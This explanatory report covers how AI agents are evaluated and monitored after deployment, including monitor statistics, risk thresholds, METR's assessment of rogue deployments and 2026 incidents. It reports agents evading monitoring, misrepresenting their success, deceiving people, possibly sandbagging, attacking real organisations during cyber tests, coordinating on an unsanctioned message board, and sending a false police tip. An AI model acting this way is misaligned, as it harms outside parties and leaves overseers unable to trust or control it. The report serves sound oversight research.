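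Agents are harder to replay because their actions have effects, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs, and in 49.5 per cent when the simulator also had the original record, the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler method for companies that deploy agents, which is to give the new model the recorded tool outputs and compare its conclusions with the old model's. This works only if the new model doesn't need information that the old one never requested.

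Replay carries little risk for live systems, but it reuses people's conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and removed identifying details automatically. They also left out business accounts and conversations with attachments. Such exclusions make the sample less representative of the work people give to agents. Replay also can't show how users will change their behaviour, for instance by giving a more capable agent riskier jobs.

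### Running in parallel, then releasing in stages

In parallel running, which engineers often call shadow mode, the new agent receives the same live requests as the old one. The software records the new agent's proposed actions but carries out only the old agent's. This shows how the new agent handles current data, slow tools and sudden peaks in demand without simulating them.

Parallel running can't show the consequences of the new agent's choices, because only the old agent's actions take effect. If the two agents agree on 97 per cent of steps, the chance that they agree on all of the first 20 is only 54 per cent. The method therefore suits single decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice, much better than long projects. It also roughly doubles the computing cost and lets a second system read live customer data. Even an agent that can only read may leak some of that data, for example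 by typing a customer's name into a web search.

In a staged release, a small share of users get the new agent first. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) gives the example of a retail forecasting agent that handles a subset of transactions, where the system automatically returns to the old version if accuracy falls. During a staged release, the agent's actions have real consequences, and users and attackers can respond to them.

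Suppose a service has a million sessions a day and gives 1 per cent of them to a new agent that causes serious harm once in 10,000 sessions. The company can expect one harmful session on the first day, instead of the 100 it could expect if the agent handled every session. But there is a 37 per cent chance that the first day passes without any, so expanding after one good day is a considerable risk. After three days, that chance falls to 5 per cent. Some harm also takes longer to surface, such as a mistake in a tax return, and going back to the old software doesn't recover a payment already sent. It therefore makes sense to stage the agent's permissions too, such as by letting it only draft payments at first and send them later.

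Evaluators need to check the steps an agent takes while in use, as well as its finished work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that many failures are visible in the steps but not in the output. It recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls, regular samples for experts to read, and a system that links each user's complaint to the record of the run.

How much harm an agent can do depends partly on how much freedom users give it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds without human intervention. However, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more than people who chat with it. In September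 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of this business use as automation, compared with about half on its chat site. A test built around the typical session would miss the long runs in which nobody is there to stop a mistake.

### Anthropic's billion decisions

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An online monitor checked every action before the agent took it. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one to two per thousand, for further automated review, as Business Today reports. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases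 a week.

It would be a mistake to read one in 47,000 as the rate at which Anthropic's agents misbehave. An undetected failure is not in the count, while a harmless action that the monitor blocked is. If p is the true rate of harmful decisions, s the share of them that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless decisions that it blocks by mistake, then

blocked share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Anthropic's figure gives only the left-hand side, the total of about 21 blocks per million decisions. Suppose the monitor wrongly blocked ten harmless decisions per million, so that about 11 of those blocks were correct. If it caught 95 per cent of harmful decisions, it missed about 600 in the month, and if it caught half, it missed about 11,000. The published figure would be the same in both cases.

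The flags and the human reviews have the same limitation. The 50 weekly cases may partly reflect how many the staff have time to read. The two systems also seem to count different things, perhaps because they cover different agents or define a transcript differently. If 100,000 flags a week are one to two per thousand transcripts, the second system examines 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month would then average only two to five per transcript, very few for agents doing research.

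To estimate how much a monitor misses, evaluators need cases whose answer they already know, or at least a stronger monitor for comparison. Claude assesses each conversation with a user for harmful activity right after replying, and Anthropic compared these assessments with those of a more expensive classifier. On Claude Fable 5, they caught 78 per cent of the conversations that the classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. This comparison leaves out any harmful conversations that both missed.

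The reported false-positive rate was 1 per cent. If this means that Claude flags one in 100 harmless conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and nearly 10,000 false ones. A person or another model then has to sort through them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that checking outputs in real time can also raise the cost of running a model by over 20 per cent.

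### Traffic that nobody watched

A monitor also can't catch problems in traffic it never receives. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week check by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, who had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's prompts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), they estimated that the system covered roughly 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic. The two figures may be compatible, since the first is for coding and the second is for agents generally. The estimate also describes the system on and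 before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Still, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of the problems in the traffic it receives, but receives only 75 per cent of the traffic, would catch 60 per cent overall.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for Anthropic's own staff switched off both the biological-weapons filters and the logging on platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. During those 11 months, the problem could not have shown up in the monitors' statistics. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, puts the traffic at 133 million conversations. Anthropic later had a model search them and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts but no clearly malicious use.

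Comparable figures from elsewhere are scarce. Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, which sets out plans rather than results. The monitoring company Codenotary says about 7 per cent of more than three million daily interactions at its customers triggered an alert, according to Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry*. That is over 3,000 times Anthropic's rate of blocked decisions, but Codenotary also counts excessive token use and repeated retries, and it sells the monitoring. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, offers a more useful comparison because she defined the behaviour before searching for it. In 8,600 real coding sessions, she and her colleagues at Transluce found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent, and of agents misrepresenting their success in another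 2 per cent or so. The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so other users' rates could be quite different.

Some failures are hard to see even in complete logs. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express (*When AI agents slip the leash*) that monitors tend to miss slow, undramatic attempts, coordination visible only across several agents, agents that edit their own logs, and agents that use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose. Detection may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than it expected. A fall in the number of blocked actions could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that monitors are missing more.

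### How many clean sessions are enough?

Suppose a company has seen no harmful event in n sessions. If each session has the same probability p of harm, independently of the others, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that harm occurs in fewer than one in a million sessions, the company needs three million sessions with no detected harm. If its monitor catches only a share s of harmful events, the upper bound on the harm rate after n such sessions is 3 / (s × n), so a monitor that catches half doubles the requirement to six million. An agent with 10,000 sessions a day would take 600 days to reach that number. The number of sessions is hardly an obstacle for a developer as large as Anthropic, whose 50 million transcripts a week add up to six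 million in less than a day.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, because sessions that share a customer's instructions, a tool or a software fault tend to fail together. If sessions come in groups of m, with a correlation r between those in the same group, statisticians divide the number of sessions, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × r to get the effective number. For three million sessions in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is only about 30,000, which raises the bound from one in a million to roughly one in 10,000.

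Such corrections don't help if the cause of the failure hasn't occurred yet. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a new kind of malicious web page could mislead all of them on the same afternoon, even after millions of sessions without a problem. The monitor's mistakes can be correlated too. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and they want evaluators to check whether a monitor can be trusted as well as what it covers. A monitor that shares the agent's blind spot will miss the same kind of event every time, however many sessions it reviews.

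### When results expire

A record of clean sessions applies to the model, instructions, tools and monitor that produced it. If the developer replaces the model, the count should in principle restart, and the monitor may need changes too. Researchers at Oxford and SaferAI warn, according to Help Net Security, that a monitor's rules remain based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them.

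Results can go out of date even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a fault often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated checks of whatever changes fastest. A deployer could also replay a fixed set of past tasks after every update. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* gives an example with 50 tasks, but even if none fail, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6 per cent, so a set that small will catch only large changes.

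### Who holds the logs?

Much of this evidence depends on someone keeping the logs. Many regulated companies wanted Anthropic to delete their prompts and answers immediately. Starting with Fable 5, Anthropic instead kept data from its most capable models for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that it did so because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless. Some customers' rules on sensitive data then prevented them from using those models.

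Anthropic has since introduced an arrangement in which customers store the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search the logs for patterns across sessions, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Alerts go to the customer, whose staff have to investigate them. This improves privacy, but unless customers report back, Anthropic can't easily measure its monitor's errors because it won't learn which alerts were correct. Sometimes nobody holds a complete record. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories, using data spread across several parties that don't share it.

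Developers can also study usage without publishing anyone's sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people in what it calls a privacy-preserving way. In this kind of analysis, a model typically labels each session and the researchers see only totals for large groups. This works well for learning how people use agents but is less suited to detecting rare harm, because three dangerous sessions among 400,000 may be too small a group to report.

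Outside researchers usually can't access private logs, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Such replays could give outsiders a rough check on a chatbot. However, WildChat contains conversations rather than agents' work, and nobody has yet shown that a public collection would do as well for agents.

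## How does evidence become a judgment about risk?

Test scores, trials and logs are evidence of what AI systems have already done. To decide whether to release a model, or whether staff may keep using it, someone has to use that evidence to judge the risk of future harm. Developers do this in six steps, though not always in this order: they name a harm, work out which abilities it requires, set a threshold (a level of ability or risk at which they will require stronger measures), test the model, estimate how much the safeguards help, and decide.

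A beginner who wants to make a dangerous virus would need to grow cells and produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, among other abilities. The 2025 biology trial tested these two, and its upper limit for the models' effect was a 2.6-fold increase in the success rate. If a developer had set its threshold at a threefold increase, the trial would have been fairly good evidence that those models were below it. If the threshold had been a twofold increase, the trial would not have shown whether the models were above or below it. A developer should therefore choose the threshold before it sees the result.

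Suppose, for illustration, that 100 beginners attempt a deadly attack each year, and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. AI then adds 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If safeguards such as filters deny help to 90 per cent of these people, AI adds one every 50 years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people one success could kill and on the model's benefits, and testing the model can't establish either. Nobody knows how many people try, either. This is partly why developers tend to describe the risk with words such as "low" instead of giving a probability.

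### Three forms of argument

A threshold framework is a set of if-then rules, which some laws now require developers to publish. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. For AI that improves AI, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

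Anthropic's threshold for the same danger is much lower than OpenAI's. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. A company working at two and a half times its old pace would be past Anthropic's threshold but only halfway to the fivefold pace in OpenAI's definition.

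A critic can refute a claim that a model is below a threshold only by getting the model to do what the threshold describes, or by showing that this is already happening. METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research supports the claim that Sol is below OpenAI's Critical level. Such support is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't catch that model secretly underperforming. The framework fails if a model below every threshold causes the harm the thresholds are meant to prevent.

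A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its systems are at a given time, considering their abilities, tendencies and safeguards together. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made risk reports a regular part of the company's safety policy. Later versions have kept the reports, which are due every three to six months.

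A risk report is harder to refute than a threshold claim, because a rating of "low" doesn't correspond to any single observation. A critic can look for a threat the report leaves out, evidence that doesn't support its conclusion, or a fact its writers didn't know. One such fact was that some of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters had been switched off for 11 months. After discovering this, Anthropic retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

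A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they have direct evidence for each. For a coding agent inside a company, the main claim might be that it can't keep running without permission. This could rest on three smaller claims: that the agent can't hide from an investigation, that staff would start one in time, and that they could then shut the agent down. To undermine the case, a critic needs to refute only one claim that the conclusion depends on. If a case needs five independent claims and its writers are 95 per cent sure of each, they should be only 77 per cent sure that all five hold.

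The three forms overlap in practice. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report went through eight named pathways by which a misaligned model could do serious damage, including sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments. This is close to a safety case, and readers can check whether it leaves out a pathway. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and challenged a premise, arguing that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. This concern gives less reason to believe the model is safe, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

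### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR, each company gave it access to its most capable internal model, including the raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information on how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

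METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, including four of its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also asked how the companies used agents. METR found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

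The evidence on motive came largely from incidents, including public cases, cases companies had reported privately to METR, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR charted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment and on benchmarks of propensity, which seems right given how often models recognise tests.

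An agent can have a "motive" for a rogue deployment without wanting power. For example, an agent that secretly takes over spare computers to meet a deadline would have started a rogue deployment. As for opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but that its quality varied and an agent could disable or fool it.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In particular, the agents couldn't hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

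The word "plausibly" makes the first half of that conclusion cautious. The second half is a definite claim that someone could refute, for instance by showing that an agent of that period had kept a large deployment hidden while the company was looking for it. That claim depends mainly on the agents' weakness at stealth and strategy, which are also the abilities METR could measure least well with automatic scoring.

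METR has openly acknowledged the limits of the exercise. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR didn't contest every redaction, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

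These omissions probably make the report milder. They hardly weaken the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since METR published it despite any pressure to soften it. They matter more for the reassuring findings, because companies with worse evidence had more reason to leave. Readers also can't tell which of the four companies has the worst problem.

### A conclusion without enough support

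Anthropic and METR agreed about the level of risk from automated AI research but disagreed about the argument for it. The worry is that AI could speed up AI development so much that new dangers arrive faster than protection against them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

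METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument was mostly about full automation, but METR pointed out that AI could accelerate research substantially long before that.

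METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It also relied on evidence that had come in since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders can use, but it would be much weaker evidence about an unreleased model.

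METR published two versions of its review and recommends the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. The other version anticipates Anthropic's corrections. A reader who saw only the corrected argument would not learn how weak the first one was.

### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is notes that it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. According to a forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, the report showed that model capabilities were growing faster than linearly but were still short of the policy's threshold of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, could have asked for an external review but had not, according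 to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR nevertheless reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the part on misalignment using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The review of the part on automated research was much deeper, because METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

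In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR again agreed with Anthropic's risk rating, which was that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed about the threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. This time the disagreement had practical consequences, because Anthropic had tied its plans for stronger protection to the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also found that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating.

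The review also came late, 113 days after the report's cut-off. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, judging by the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's figures on how much work AI does don't establish how much faster AI makes its research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. Claude reached this level for 26 per cent of the measured work in August and full autonomy for none of it. If these shares are shares of working time and all the work happens in sequence, then doing the 26 per cent instantly, with no help on the rest, would make research go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But AI had at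 least a collaborative role in more than 90 per cent of the work. If collaboration also made the remaining 74 per cent go 1.48 times as fast, research would go twice as fast with the same 26 per cent led by Claude.

METR's estimate of the pace itself is more relevant. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold is 2, so the interval includes values above and below it.

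The answer also depends on how one reads the threshold. If it covers only the acceleration that AI caused, the number is smaller. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. If the comparison is with a time before AI helped at all, the number is larger, because researchers were already using AI before October 2025. If it had already made them 10 per cent faster, the pace would now be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1 times the rate without AI. A slightly different definition therefore moves the result across the threshold, and further measurement of the current models would not resolve this.

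Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed, thezvi reports. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that an analysis of where the company stood would follow within weeks.

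Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. An earlier amendment had said that the company "may imminently meet" it. Anthropic said it based the new conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before that amendment, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

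The dispute has narrowed since the summer. Anthropic and Cotra both hold that the company has met the threshold, but they disagree about whether the summer's models had already met it. The date matters because it determines whether the protections were late. The determination appears in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. That makes it more credible, but a company about to sell shares also has a legal interest in warning investors of every danger it can think of. The fuller analysis that McCandlish promised would have to show the forecasts behind the determination, and it had apparently not appeared by early December.

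Anthropic has also slowed some of its work. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so the delay was not a result of the determination. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, with an exemption for safety and security work. techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough and which research counts as safety. The objection is fair, and it applies to the last step of every voluntary framework, where the company decides whether its response to reaching a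 threshold is sufficient.

### Numbers or judgment?

The dispute over the doubling supports most of the arguments against numerical thresholds. The measurement may be too uncertain to show which side of the threshold a company is on, even though the number looks precise. A company can also choose a baseline or benchmark that keeps it just below the threshold, perhaps without noticing its own bias. And crossing the threshold changes the risk very little, since a pace of 2.1 is hardly more dangerous than one of 1.9.

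A company can reduce these problems by deciding in advance how to act under uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic would have had to act if it had promised to do so as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling, but could have waited if it had promised to act only once a doubling was proven. Outsiders could have held the company to either rule. METR could write that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold only because Anthropic had set one. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because stronger security takes months to build.

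Experts can adapt their judgment to new evidence, but also to what their employer would like. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the policy asks for a strong argument but that Anthropic can change its contents at any time, so it comes down to trust. Independent experts can also be wrong. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to thezvi, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Experts also overestimated success rates in the biology trial, so they don't always err in the same direction. When a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of its research, the public can't check the judgment.

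Someone has to judge the evidence in any case. In August, Anthropic's best tests had saturated, so a rule based on them could not have detected further gains in capability. In May, METR was free to use evidence from outside the report, which let it recognise that a badly argued conclusion was probably right. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of automated AI research, such as how researchers spend their time and how often errors get past human review, but stress that none is sufficient alone. Weighing them against each other also takes judgment.

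Experts can make their judgments easier to refute by stating a probability, publishing disagreements with colleagues and saying in advance what would change their minds. METR did some of this when it gave a range for Anthropic's acceleration and let a researcher publish an estimate of AI's effect at the company, with a note that others at METR disagreed. It was less precise in May, when it predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months. Before METR repeats the exercise, it could specify how long a deployment would have to survive, and against what kind of investigation, for that prediction to count as correct.

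## What happens when the test itself causes harm?

Evaluators test whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack by having it attack practice targets, usually with the public version's filters and monitors switched off. After three such tests, Anthropic ran its anti-hacking filters on the records. Every filter was triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, during the instructions, so the tests could not have run with the filters on.

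Evaluators also make the practice targets realistic, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. But a model that can't tell a test from the real world also can't tell when its target is a real company. Both choices make real damage more likely, and in 2026 agents under test repeatedly got into systems that belonged to outsiders.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents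 were probably responsible.

Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and the model got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model compromised a third organisation, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

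On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems in January. SC Media reports that the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete and tried eight times to quit. It couldn't, so it looked for other ways to finish.

AISI's case was different because it had connected the model to the internet on purpose. In 122 runs with internet access, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live sites. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI reported this on 4 August and found no resulting harm and no escape from the test environment.

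The cases Anthropic disclosed on 9 October were milder, and some came from internal use rather than tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of an unsolved homicide, but the police's software marked the tip as spam. Other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

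| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, through Anthropic's review |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research model | April at the earliest | 23–24 July, through Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, through Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, through Anthropic's review |

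Google and Meta have had cases too, though the public evidence is less specific. Both gave METR access for its Frontier Risk Report in May, which documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the incidents came from all the major AI companies and included escapes from test environments. Some happened outside evaluations.

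### What a search can miss

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three cases by the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, so a company that waits for complaints will miss cases like these.

The three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If another company had the same rate and read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts, it would have a 65 per cent chance of finding no such runs.

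Even the full review missed a case, because Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the transcripts where Claude might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff found that set in August, while they were gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet started.

Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but finding known cases again is a weak check on the method. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time, and the searchers already knew what these four looked like.

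Monitors that read finished transcripts can also miss harm. When Anthropic tested one on the Mythos 5 case, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. The research model's reasoning had the opposite effect, and the monitor would probably have missed that case if the model hadn't written about the harm it had done. It would make sense to screen every transcript both with and without the reasoning.

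Sometimes the record itself is false. In the Hugging Face investigation, 7 per cent of the transcripts examined were spoofed, according to noze.

ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic found the milder cases only after it widened the review from tests that should have been offline to tests and internal work on real websites. A company that checked only its hacking tests would have missed the false police tip.

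A report of few or no incidents means little unless the company also says which transcripts it searched, how it chose them, and how many planted cases the search caught. The company may also not be reporting everything it knows. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters found in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters had made it public. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. That is only a suspicion, but it is consistent with how long Anthropic took to find its own incidents. Anthropic's longer list is therefore poor evidence that its models behave worse than other companies' models.

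### Investigating from outside

A company can also get the explanation wrong. In July, Anthropic described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had apparently believed that the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that description and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

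Anthropic changed its view of the Mythos 5 case after researchers reran it from various points in the transcript. In the reruns, SC Media reports, the model judged only 1 per cent of the systems' responses to be signs of a real system. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same responses without the rest of the record put the figure at 79 per cent. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When the researchers added stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued as before. When they told it directly that the internet was real, it never went through with the attack.

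On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. Investigators should also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in their training led to the behaviour.

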